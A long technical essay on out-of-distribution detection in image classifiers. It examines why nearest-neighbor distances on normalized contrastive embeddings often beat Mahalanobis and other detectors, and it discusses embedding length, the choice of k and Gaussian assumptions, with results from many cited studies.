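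Sampling error is less of a problem for distances than for densities. Gu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured distance differs from its large-sample value by at most

C(β_n² + β_n √(k/n)), where β_n² = (4/n)[(d + 1) log 2n + log(8/δ)].

Here C depends on the distribution of the data, and the number of coordinates d is no longer an exponent. For ImageNet with 2,048 coordinates and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.10 × C. Neighbor distances can therefore be stable even if the densities computed from them are useless.

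### The curse of dimensionality

Stable distances are little help if they are nearly the same for every image. In high dimensions, random points tend to be almost equally far from one another, which is one aspect of the curse of dimensionality. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate the problem with 50,000 points spread evenly over a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs sides of about 0.996 to contain ten of the points, so even the nearest neighbors come from almost the whole space.

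Embeddings of photographs are far from evenly spread, so the example doesn't describe them directly. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that the gap in average estimated density between high-density and low-density regions is at least the true gap minus an error of order (k/n)^(1/m) + 1/√k. This guarantee weakens as the dimension m rises, but that doesn't prove that detection gets worse.

Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN) changes how the classifier is trained. A normal classifier computes each class's logit by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the products. SNN adds only the s largest products, which may come from different features for each class and image. The logit for "dog" might use features for the tail and nose, while the logit for "bird" uses others.

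With CIFAR-100 as ID data, SNN lowered the average FPR95 of the neighbor distance from 47.2% to 31.3%, raised AUROC from 85.3% to 90.8%, and slightly improved classification accuracy. The six test sets include the resized LSUN images that Tack and colleagues found to be faulty. SNN also helped with near-OOD data, lowering FPR95 from 58.3% to 50.1% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data.

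It is less clear that the lower dimension caused the improvement. SNN computes distances at test time with the full normalized embedding, so the number of coordinates stays the same. Ghosal and colleagues also trained networks that kept a quarter of the features but selected them differently.

| Features kept in training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47.2% | 85.3% |
| A random quarter | 42.2% | 85.0% |
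| The least relevant quarter | 64.0% | 80.8% |
| The most relevant quarter (SNN) | 31.3% | 90.8% |

The number of features does not seem to be the main problem. Keeping a random quarter of them gave less than a third of the FPR95 improvement from keeping the most relevant quarter, and it did not improve AUROC. Keeping only 5% of the features worked less well than keeping a quarter, which is consistent with too small a subspace losing information. The 2,048 penultimate features also work better on ImageNet than the projection head's 128 outputs, so having fewer coordinates is not better in itself.

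Irrelevant directions are a more specific explanation, supported by evidence from tabular data. In *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023) trained networks without labels on 26 datasets, using tasks such as contrastive learning and rotation prediction. With neighbor distance as the score, none of the resulting embeddings detected anomalies as well as the raw data did.

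One of the datasets describes network connections, some of them attacks, with only three features. On the raw data, every detector had an AUROC of at least 87.9%, and the median was 99.7%. On the embeddings from a rotation task, the AUROC of the neighbor distance fell to 71.8%, while three other detectors stayed around 99%. A classifier trained with labels could still separate attacks from normal connections in those embeddings, so they kept the relevant information, but other variation dominated the distances.

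Mai and colleagues then dropped the top 10% of principal components, the directions in which the training embeddings varied most, and recovered most of the lost performance. Sehwag and colleagues also found high-variance directions unhelpful in images. Mahalanobis distance gives these directions less weight, but the Euclidean neighbor distance does not. The neighbor score assumes nothing about the shape of the ID distribution, but it relies on Euclidean distance being a good measure of similarity.

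### The choice of k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and used a validation procedure from earlier work to choose one for each ID dataset.

| ID data | k | Training images per class | k as a share of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,280 on average | about 78% |

With k = 50 on CIFAR-10, the score can reflect local density within a class. On ImageNet, the 1,000th neighbor of a typical dog photograph is near the far side of its class, and for the smallest classes, which have fewer than 1,000 images, it must belong to another class. The score there measures the extent of the class around the image more than the density near the image. On CIFAR-100, the neighborhood covers much of a class.

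This can still work well for detection. If a class has contracted almost to a point, all its images are about equally far from a novel image, so any k up to the size of the class gives nearly the same distance. Problems start when k is larger than the class. In the circle example, each class has three points. With k = 4, the fourth-nearest neighbor of the familiar point at 7 degrees is in the other class, at a distance of 1.33. The novel point at 45 degrees has a distance of 0.77, so the detector wrongly ranks the familiar point as more novel.

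Density estimation theory suggests a k much smaller than 1,000 for ImageNet. Under the conditions of Zhao and Lai, the best k grows in proportion to n^(2/(d+2)). If we ignore the unknown constant, the best k is about 10 for 1.28 million images with an intrinsic dimension of 10, and about 1 at the full dimension of the sphere. A k of 1,000 would suit data with about two dimensions. The success of k = 1,000 is therefore some evidence that the method works for a reason other than accurate density estimation.

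Other researchers have used smaller values of k. Ghosal and colleagues set k to 20 on CIFAR-100, with a different network, and found that moderate changes made little difference. On raw tabular data, Mai and colleagues found stable results for k from 1 to 50. Rainey and colleagues compared 1, 10 and 100 on radar images and considered the differences insignificant. But on a set of 114 images, one of their networks flagged 88.6% with k = 1 and 71.9% with k = 100.

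### Subsampling, speed and average distance

Storing the embeddings of all ImageNet training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of them works almost as well if k is reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. Average FPR95 rose by 0.7 points for the SupCon network and fell by 0.4 points for the cross-entropy network.

Scaling k in proportion to the training set size n means the neighborhood still covers the same share of the data. With ten neighbors instead of 1,000, the random error in the estimated density grows from about 3% to 32%. But the density depends on a high power of the distance, so even in ten dimensions a 32% error in density corresponds to an error of only about 3% in distance. High dimension therefore makes the distances insensitive to subsampling, even though it makes the density estimate unreliable.

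The search is fast. With the SupCon network, processing one image took 10.5 milliseconds when searching all the training embeddings and 7.0 when searching 1% of them. Maximum softmax probability on the cross-entropy network also took 7.0 milliseconds, so searching the smaller set added no measurable time. The distance calculation uses Faiss, a similarity-search library, and its speed hardly depends on k for k below 1,000.

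A variant of the score averages the distances to all k nearest neighbors instead of using only the k-th. Sun and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well on ImageNet when each used its best k. They prefer the k-th distance because it leads directly to the density estimate, but this advantage is modest because that estimate is so unreliable.

Gu and colleagues found larger differences in data that already contained anomalies. The average distance had a slightly higher AUROC on all six of their higher-dimensional datasets, but on a dataset of handwritten digits, the k-th distance reached 84.2% and the average only 53.7%. A likely reason is that similar anomalies are each other's nearest neighbors, which lowers their average distance, a problem that a clean training set prevents.

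### Other detectors on the same embeddings

The neighbor distance is one of many detectors that do not assume Gaussian data. Sun and colleagues compared it with five others on the same SupCon embeddings, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, repeated the comparison for a network trained with cross-entropy to recognize coughs, sneezes and other vocal sounds. One competitor is the one-class support vector machine, which Sohn and colleagues also used. The other four work as follows:

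- An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features, and flags points that end up alone after few splits.
- LODA combines histograms of many random one-dimensional projections.
- The principal-component detector, as Sun and colleagues describe it, flags points with large values along low-variance directions.
- The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors.

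| Detector | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | Vocal sounds FPR95 | Vocal sounds AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbor distance | 11.1% | 97.9% | 43.9% | 92.4% |
| Principal components | 37.3% | 83.1% | 93.9% | 51.9% |
| Local outlier factor | 40.1% | 93.5% | 70.7% | 85.2% |
| One-class support vector machine | 52.3% | 65.2% | 61.2% | 76.7% |
| Isolation forest | 65.5% | 77.0% | 97.2% | 52.1% |
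| LODA | 76.4% | 62.6% | 97.8% | 32.7% |

The neighbor distance is clearly ahead in both columns of results, so dropping the Gaussian assumption isn't enough to make a detector good. Gu and colleagues attribute the isolation forest's weakness in high dimensions to its random splits missing many of the features.

The size of the lead is less certain, because Sun and colleagues chose k by validation but list only one fixed setting for each competitor. The support vector machine's settings look especially unfavorable. The machine compares two embeddings u and v with the function exp(−‖u − v‖²/512). If the embeddings had length 1, as they do for the neighbor distance, this value would never fall below 0.99, even for opposite points, and the detector could hardly distinguish nearby points from distant ones.

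The ranking also changes with the data. Gu and colleagues ran similar detectors on 23 real tabular datasets and found no significant differences between the detectors, except that the local outlier factor did worse. However, the local outlier factor beat the neighbor distances on three datasets with 617 to 4,970 features. On one of these, made from spoken letters, its AUROC was 73.3%, against 68.1% for the average neighbor distance. In more than 20,000 synthetic tests, the isolation forest failed slightly less often than either neighbor distance.

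Mai and colleagues trained their detectors only on normal data, which is closer to the novelty detection setting. Of these detectors, the neighbor distance performed best overall, but its performance declined the most when they added uninformative features.

### Results on sound and radar

Bukhsh and Saeed also compared the neighbor distance with scores that use a classifier's outputs or gradients. On the network for vocal sounds, the neighbor distance had an average FPR95 of 43.9% over seven test sets, compared with 61.8% for the best alternative. The gap almost disappeared with another architecture, EfficientNet. There, the neighbor distance had an FPR95 of 16.7%, compared with 16.8% for ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input.

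On a network trained to recognize spoken English keywords, the neighbor distance had an average FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 20.0% for ODIN. ODIN was better on five of the seven test sets, but the neighbor distance did much better on the two hardest, which consist of short spoken words like the training data. With Spanish keywords as the novel data, for example, the neighbor distance had an FPR95 of 39.4%, compared with 56.2% for ODIN.

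The classifier can still be right about inputs that the detector flags as novel. Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of object, with heavy artificial noise added, and examined four of the networks closely. The detector flagged every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise. With k = 1, it also flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated radar images without the added noise, although the networks classified 91% to 99% of those images correctly. It flagged fewer of the real radar images taken from similar angles (16% to 32%), but the networks were less accurate on them (69% to 87%).

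Within the set of real images, the flag did carry some information about errors. One network classified 52% of the flagged images correctly and 76% of the others. Rainey and colleagues conclude that, across datasets, the distance is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because a classifier can work well on images that look quite different from its training data.

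## Embedding length and why the features are normalized

Sun and colleagues found that dividing each embedding by its length before computing the neighbor distance lowered the average FPR95 of their SupCon network for ImageNet by 61 points, to 38.5%. The raw distance must therefore have accepted about 99.5% of the novel images, more than the 95% that random scores would accept.

Sun and colleagues, like Tack and colleagues, found that familiar images tend to have longer embeddings. They remove the length, whereas CSI's score multiplies similarity by it. The two choices are compatible because a longer embedding raises CSI's familiarity score but can also increase a Euclidean distance.

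### How length distorts a distance

Suppose two test embeddings each have one nearby training embedding.

| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test embedding | 12 | 1.5 |
| Length of training embedding | 10 | 2 |
| Angle between them | 10° | 60° |
| Raw distance | 2.77 | 1.80 |
| Distance after normalization | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity × test length | 11.8 | 0.75 |

The raw distance ranks the OOD image as more familiar, although its embedding points in a direction much further from that of the training embedding. Normalization corrects the order. CSI's product also ranks the two images correctly, while keeping the length.

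For two vectors a and b with angle θ between them, the squared distance has two parts:

‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + ‖a‖ ‖b‖ (2 − 2 cos θ).

The last factor is the squared distance after normalization. Before normalization, the squared distance is 4 + 120 × 0.030 ≈ 7.6 for the ID image and 0.25 + 3 × 1 = 3.25 for the OOD image. More than half of the ID image's 7.6 comes from the difference in length, and the rest comes from a small difference in angle, scaled up by the factor of 120.

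This example works only if a training embedding is short. If every training embedding had length 10, the OOD embedding would be at least 8.5 away from all of them. But with wide angles, an OOD embedding can be closer to the training data than an ID embedding even if all training embeddings are equally long. For example, if a training embedding has length 10, an ID embedding of length 10 at 60 degrees from it is 10 away, while an OOD embedding of length 5 at 70 degrees is 9.5 away.

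### Length as a score of its own

Tack and colleagues tested the two parts of CSI's contrastive score separately on one-class networks trained with the full CSI loss. They averaged the AUROC values over classes.

| ID data | Cosine similarity only | Length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad categories) | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-30 | 83.2% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

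Embedding length alone did better than similarity to the nearest training image on all three datasets, and combining the two improved on length alone by at most 1.1 points. This helps explain why CSI's performance dropped so little when a few cluster centers replaced the training set.

Length may be more useful in the one-class setting, because the contrastive loss spreads images of the single class apart, which makes distances less informative. Even so, discarding length can lower performance, as it did by about six points on ImageNet-30.

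*T2FNorm* (2024), a training method for classifiers, normalizes the features during training but computes the novelty score from unnormalized features, so the score still reflects their length. The paper reports better detection with no loss of classification accuracy.

### Why familiar images have longer embeddings

Contrastive training affects the length of embeddings, which is surprising because the loss depends only on normalized vectors. Doubling the length of every embedding leaves the loss unchanged. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening embeddings is an easy way to make two views of an image more similar. If the embeddings of two views stay a distance of 1 apart, the angle between them is 29 degrees when both have length 2, but less than 6 degrees when both have length 10.

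Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give a firmer explanation. Moving an embedding along its own direction does not change its cosine similarity to anything, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Each training step is therefore perpendicular to the embedding, and by Pythagoras's theorem it makes the embedding longer:

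‖new z‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖step‖².

A step that pulls an embedding z toward a partner at angle φ has length γ sin φ / ‖z‖, where γ is the learning rate. With γ = 1 and an angle of 60 degrees, an embedding of length 2 moves by 0.43 and grows to 2.05, while an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.09 and hardly grows. On this account, embeddings lengthen as a by-product of turning, and the loss does not directly reward the added length.

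Embeddings in regions with many similar training images should grow most, because they receive the most updates. In simulations with four classes, Draganov and colleagues found longer embeddings in dense regions and for frequent classes. When they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, embeddings were slightly shorter for its test images than for its training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. The pattern was the same when they swapped the datasets. If frequency also affects length in real networks, a length score may wrongly flag ID images from rare classes as novel.

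The proof treats each embedding as a point that can move freely, but the embeddings in a network all depend on the same weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make the embeddings shrink during training. With SimSiam, a related method that uses no negatives, they sometimes shrank even without weight decay. The network isn't trained on novel images, so the length of a novel image's embedding depends on how the network generalizes. Draganov and colleagues leave open how to bound an image's dissimilarity from the training data using its embedding length.

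Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier explanation, which also covers ordinary classifiers, in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They relate length to classifier confidence, measuring length by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the features. They derive a weight for each feature and class from the network's later layers, then replace every weight with +1 or −1 to obtain a "hidden classifier".

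For example, suppose the features are (3, 2, 0, 0). A class with weights (+1, +1, −1, −1) scores 5, which equals the ℓ1 norm, while a class with weights (+1, −1, +1, −1) scores 1. The norm equals the highest score whenever all the active features have weight +1 for the same class. Park and colleagues prove that the norm and the highest score converge if training aligns the features with the weights in this way. In that case, length separates ID from OOD images for the same reason that confidence does, so it should also fail when the hidden classifier is confident about a novel image.

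The argument applies to any labels that require a network to tell images apart. To test this, Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of labels. Embedding length separated novel images from the training images even when the labels were random, but not when every image had the same label. It also separated novel images from held-out ID images when the labels were the true classes, or when each label covered altered copies of one image, which resembles contrastive learning without labels.

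They also found that the separation persists when weight decay shrinks all the features, so it does not depend on embeddings growing overall. The ordinary norm ignores which features are inactive, even though ID images also have characteristic patterns of inactivity. Their negative-aware norm accounts for both active and inactive features.

### Normalizing before a Gaussian score

Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by its variance, but this does not correct for an image whose embedding is unusually long or short. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) therefore normalizes the features first, then computes the distance as Lee and colleagues did.

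Müller and Hein start from the fact that Gaussians in many dimensions produce vectors of nearly equal length. With 1,000 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, the lengths cluster around 31.6 and typically vary by about 2%. In SwinV2-B, an image classifier, they found that the lengths of the feature vectors vary much more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes.

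Images with short features had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or not, so the detector accepted many of the OOD ones. With NINCO as the OOD data, normalizing the features lowered FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. When Müller and Hein rescaled the OOD features, lengthening them improved detection and shortening them made it worse, which is good evidence that length itself caused errors.

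The same problem affects images that should be easy to detect. An image of a single color has little variation, which often leads to weak activations and short features. A test with such artificial images counts as failed if the FPR95 is at least 10%. On three networks, plain Mahalanobis distance failed between 5 and 14 of 17 such tests, but it failed none after the features were normalized.

They then compared 44 ImageNet networks, averaging FPR95 over the five OpenOOD test sets.

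| Network | Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis | Neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary classifier | 49.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |

Normalization helped on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Both were trained with augreg, a selected mix of image alterations and regularization. Their feature lengths already vary roughly as a Gaussian predicts, so normalization has little to correct.

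Müller and Hein dispute that in-distribution features are longer in general. They say Park and colleagues observed this mostly in simple networks trained for a very long time. The disagreement matters more for a detector that uses length as a score than for one that removes it. Normalization can help whenever length varies for reasons unrelated to novelty, whichever group has the longer features.

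Normalization also helps a third kind of score. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) estimates the density of the features with a normalizing flow, a network that assigns a density to each point. The "normalizing" in the name does not refer to embedding length. Normalizing the features substantially improved detection on far-OOD data. Without this step, according to the paper, a perfect picture of a cat could count as novel because its feature vector is unusually long.

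### Partial normalization

A detector can also shrink differences in length without removing them. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each feature vector by a power of its length:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

The new length is ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 the lengths don't change, and with β = 1 every vector has length 1. With β = 0.5, lengths of 12 and 1.5 become 3.5 and 1.2. A negative β exaggerates the differences in length.

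The best β varied widely between networks and test sets, and was sometimes negative. To choose β without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues use two properties of the ID features: how many directions they vary in locally, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Across twelve transformers, FPR95 averaged 37.2% with raw features, 36.0% with fully normalized ones and 35.3% with the chosen β. Normalization made two of the ViT networks about three points worse.

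These gains are small compared with the 51 points that normalization added on the SupCon ResNet-50. The difference may come from the training loss. SupCon normalizes the projection head's output before computing the loss, so the loss doesn't directly control the features' length.

### How much credit belongs to normalization

Sun and colleagues attribute the success of the neighbor distance largely to its lack of distributional assumptions, but some of their comparisons cannot separate that advantage from the effect of normalization. On the cross-entropy network for ImageNet, the neighbor distance had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues does not include normalization, so the two detectors probably differed in normalization as well as in distributional assumptions.

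Normalization would not necessarily have closed that gap. On the ordinary ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested, it made Mahalanobis distance slightly worse, and Mahalanobis distance already performed much better than the neighbor distance. Their network was more accurate than the one Sun and colleagues used (80.9% against 75.1%), and the test sets differed.

The comparison between SSD+ and KNN+ has fewer confounds. Both used the same SupCon network, and on ImageNet KNN+ had an FPR95 of 38.5% and SSD+ 63.2%. Sehwag and colleagues already normalize the embeddings in both SSD and SSD+. If Sun and colleagues did the same, normalization cannot explain the difference of about 25 points, which must then come from how the two scores represent the training data.

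However, another Gaussian score, normalized Mahalanobis distance, was 2.5 points better than the neighbor distance on the SupCon network that Müller and Hein tested. It used a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix for the variation within classes, whereas SSD+, as Sehwag and colleagues designed it, fits one Gaussian to all the training data. For SupCon features on ImageNet, normalization therefore seems to matter much more than the choice between neighbor distance and a well-fitted Gaussian.

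## Whether neighbor distances suit contrastive embeddings better than Gaussian models

Sun and colleagues argue that the neighbor distance suits learned embeddings better than a Gaussian model does. Their argument comes down to four claims:

1. The embeddings of a class do not follow a Gaussian distribution.
2. Mahalanobis distance assumes that they do, and this makes it worse at detecting novel images.
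3. The neighbor distance assumes no shape, so it avoids the problem.
4. Contrastive training packs each class tightly, which makes distances to neighbors informative.

The embeddings are almost certainly not Gaussian. It is much less clear that this is why the Gaussian scores did worse in their experiments.

### The normality test

The evidence against Gaussian embeddings comes from a footnote, where Sun and colleagues report applying the Henze-Zirkler test to the embeddings of each class and rejecting normality at the 5% level. In the footnote, they don't specify which network produced the embeddings or how far the embeddings depart from normality.

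The test, which Henze and Zirkler published in 1990, first standardizes the n embeddings of a class. It subtracts their mean and rescales them by their covariance, so that Gaussian data would form a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. It then compares the characteristic function of the standardized data with that of a Gaussian. A characteristic function averages the waves cos(t·y) and sin(t·y) over the data points y, for every direction and frequency t, and it determines a distribution completely. For a standard Gaussian it equals exp(−‖t‖²/2). The test statistic is

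T = n ∫ |ψ(t) − exp(−‖t‖²/2)|² w(t) dt,

where ψ is the characteristic function of the standardized embeddings and w gives low frequencies more weight. The test rejects normality if T is larger than Gaussian data would produce 5% of the time.

T is n times an integral that measures the misfit, so the test becomes more sensitive as the data grow. For Gaussian data, the integral shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and T stays about the same size. For any other distribution, the integral settles at a positive value, however small, so ten times as many images give a T about ten times as large. With CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class, even a slight departure from a Gaussian could lead to rejection.

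The embeddings also fail the test by construction. Normalized embeddings all have length 1, but a Gaussian that varies in every direction has zero probability of producing a point of exactly that length. Unnormalized features from a standard ResNet are never negative, which also rules out a Gaussian. On ImageNet, each class has about 1,280 images and each embedding has 2,048 features, so the class's covariance matrix has no inverse, and Henze and Zirkler define the test to reject in that case.

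Mahalanobis distance can work for novelty detection even when the embeddings are not Gaussian. It only has to rank images correctly, which requires the regions of equal density to be ellipsoids around the mean. For example, points spread evenly through a ball are not Gaussian, but a Mahalanobis threshold at the ball's edge accepts all of them and flags everything outside.

A perfect Gaussian fit does not guarantee good detection either. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) simulated known and novel data from Gaussian distributions with different means in one dimension and the same mean in all the others. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 83.1%, because random variation in the other dimensions hid the difference in means.

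### Comparisons on the same network

Sun and colleagues provide the stronger evidence in experiments that apply both kinds of score to the same trained network. The table gives FPR95, averaged over each experiment's test sets. The Gaussian score is SSD+ for the SupCon networks and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues for the others.

| Network | Training loss | ID data | Gaussian score | Neighbor distance |
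|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SupCon | CIFAR-10 | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| DenseNet-101 | SupCon | CIFAR-10 | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| DenseNet-101 | SupCon | CIFAR-100 | 43.4% | 37.3% |
| ResNet-50 | SupCon | ImageNet | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | ImageNet | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Cross-entropy | ImageNet | 63.2% | 38.0% |

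Neighbor distance has a better average than the Gaussian model in every comparison. With SupCon on CIFAR-10, its lead also holds on four harder test sets, including CIFAR-100 (38.8% against 45.5%, where lower is better). With the ViT-B/16 vision transformer, it does better on all four test sets, from iNaturalist (7.3% against 17.6%) to Places (56.5% against 84.1%).

Some of the averages come from mixed results. On the cross-entropy network for CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest-neighbor distance on three of the five test sets, including SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%). Its average was worse because it did so badly on LSUN and Places365. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists similar results for SupCon on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. SSD+ averages 67.2% and KNN+ 60.2%, but almost the whole gap comes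 from LSUN. On the other four sets, the averages are 64.1% and 63.0%. A poorly fitting Gaussian could still explain the gaps, since the misfit may matter only in the regions where certain novel images fall, but it doesn't make the Gaussian score worse in general.

For the cross-entropy ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 42% on SUN and Places, so it tended to rank novel images as more familiar than ImageNet images. A wrong shape alone seems unlikely to explain such a bad result. Müller and Hein found that the same kind of score beat the neighbor distance on an ordinary ResNet-50.

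The transformer result has not held up well either. When Janiak and colleagues tested twelve transformers on ImageNet, the neighbor distance had an average FPR95 of 40.1%, compared with 37.2% for plain Mahalanobis distance, which did better on nine of the twelve. With normalized features, Mahalanobis distance did better on all twelve. Their test sets differed from those in the earlier experiment, but both experiments included iNaturalist and Textures, on which the neighbor distance had clearly done better the first time. Differences between the networks or in the implementation probably explain part of the reversal.

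### One Gaussian or a thousand

The largest gap on a contrastive network is between SSD+ and KNN+ on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute it to ImageNet's larger number of classes and more complex data, which they say make a Gaussian model of each class less realistic. This explanation holds only if SSD+ fits one Gaussian per class, as Sun and colleagues describe it, rather than the single Gaussian that Sehwag and colleagues preferred.

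The running times suggest that the comparison used a thousand Gaussians. SSD+ took 28.3 milliseconds per image, of which the network needs about 7. Evaluating a single Gaussian takes about 4 million multiplications (2,048²), which should add almost no time, while evaluating a thousand one by one would take about 4.2 billion. Searching all the training embeddings takes about 2.6 billion and added only 3.4 milliseconds. This evidence is indirect, since the Gaussian score may have run on slower hardware or with less efficient code.

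If each class had its own covariance matrix, the main problem was probably a shortage of data. Suppose that a class really is Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction. The variances that a detector would estimate along the principal directions then depend on the number of images, and random matrix theory gives their approximate range:

| Covariance matrix | Images | Features | Estimated variances |
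|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class, ResNet-18 | 5,000 | 512 | 0.46 to 1.74 |
| One ImageNet class, ResNet-50 | about 1,280 | 2,048 | exactly 0 in at least 769 directions |
| All ImageNet classes pooled, ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 2,048 | 0.92 to 1.08 |

Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates. For a single ImageNet class, the division is impossible without a correction, and the result then depends heavily on the correction used. This explanation also fits the sizes of the gaps, about five points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues mention that inverting the covariance matrix can be numerically unstable, but treat this as a matter of convenience.

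If SSD+ used a single Gaussian instead, the covariance estimate would be accurate, but the model would treat 1,000 classes as one cluster. Suppose the images in each of three classes all map to a single point on the unit circle, with the classes at 90, 210 and 330 degrees. Their overall mean is the center, and their variance is 1/2 in every direction. A novel image on the circle halfway between two classes then has the same squared Mahalanobis distance as the training images, which is 2. Its nearest-neighbor distance is 1, while theirs is 0. The tighter and more evenly spaced the classes are, the less a single Gaussian can distinguish novel images from training images within the directions the classes span.

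Neither version of SSD+ therefore isolates the effect of non-Gaussian classes. A better test keeps one mean per class but estimates a shared covariance from the images of all classes. Müller and Hein's normalized Mahalanobis distance does this, and it slightly outperformed the neighbor distance on their SupCon network. Because this method still models every class as Gaussian, non-Gaussian classes are unlikely to explain most of the 25-point gap.

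A separate Gaussian for each class can also work if there are enough images for the number of features. Keshtmand and colleagues used encoders with only 128 outputs and datasets with at least 500 training images per class. Per-class Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than kernel density estimation, which assumes no overall shape, on 12 of the 16 dataset pairs with SupCon, ten with cross-entropy and all 16 with MoCo. The largest SupCon gap was 97.1% against 75.4%, with clothing images as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data.

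These results count against the idea that fewer assumptions give better detection. They are weaker evidence about neighbor distance, because kernel density estimation normally uses a fixed kernel width, while a neighborhood grows where data are sparse. Mahalanobis distance also used class labels in this comparison, but kernel density estimation did not.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance did poorly because it added up variation that had nothing to do with the classes. Their repair, called relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts that variation. It compares the distance to the closest class with the distance to the training data as a whole:

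RMD(x) = min over c of [D_c(z) − D₀(z)].

Here D_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c, using one covariance matrix for the variation within classes. D₀ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, using the covariance of all the training embeddings. A higher score means a more novel image. Apart from a constant and a factor of −2, D_c − D₀ is the logarithm of a ratio of two Gaussian densities, so the method still assumes Gaussian distributions.

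Suppose two classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and variance 1 in both directions. The combined data have variance 10 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical.

| Image | Position | D_c (closest class) | D₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, but unusual in the shared direction | (3, 2) | 4 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| Novel, between the classes | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The ordinary distance doesn't distinguish the two images. The relative distance cancels the vertical coordinate, which is the same for both classes, and gives the novel image a much higher novelty score. In the simulation, this correction raised AUROC from 83.1% to 100%.

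Real features behaved similarly when Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The novel images lay farther out than the familiar ones in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups were about equally far out in the remaining directions, which together made up much of the total distance. The relative distance raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%. With the datasets swapped, AUROC rose from 88.5% to 89.7%, and on a genomics benchmark it rose from 53.1% to 69.0%.

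They also replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, which can represent curved and skewed distributions, on the same CIFAR-100 task. The flow densities alone reached 76.1%, only about one point better than Mahalanobis distance. Subtracting a background flow raised that to 78.3%, still below the 81.0% of the Gaussian version. The flows had only one layer, and a CIFAR-100 class has just 500 training images, so a better density model might have gained more. Even so, removing the shared variation helped about five times as much as dropping the Gaussian assumption.

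The finding that high-variance directions separate novel images best is the opposite of what Sehwag and colleagues found with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data. The two studies used different encoders, and one measured covariance within classes while the other measured it over the whole dataset. Janiak and colleagues found no general rule across their transformers. Some came close to their best detection with a few high-variance directions, while one performed best using mainly low-variance directions.

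They did find a statistic of the ID features that tracks how well Mahalanobis distance works across networks. It is the number of directions in which the features vary locally, multiplied by how steeply the within-class variance falls off. Lower values go with better detection. Neither factor measures how close the features are to a Gaussian.

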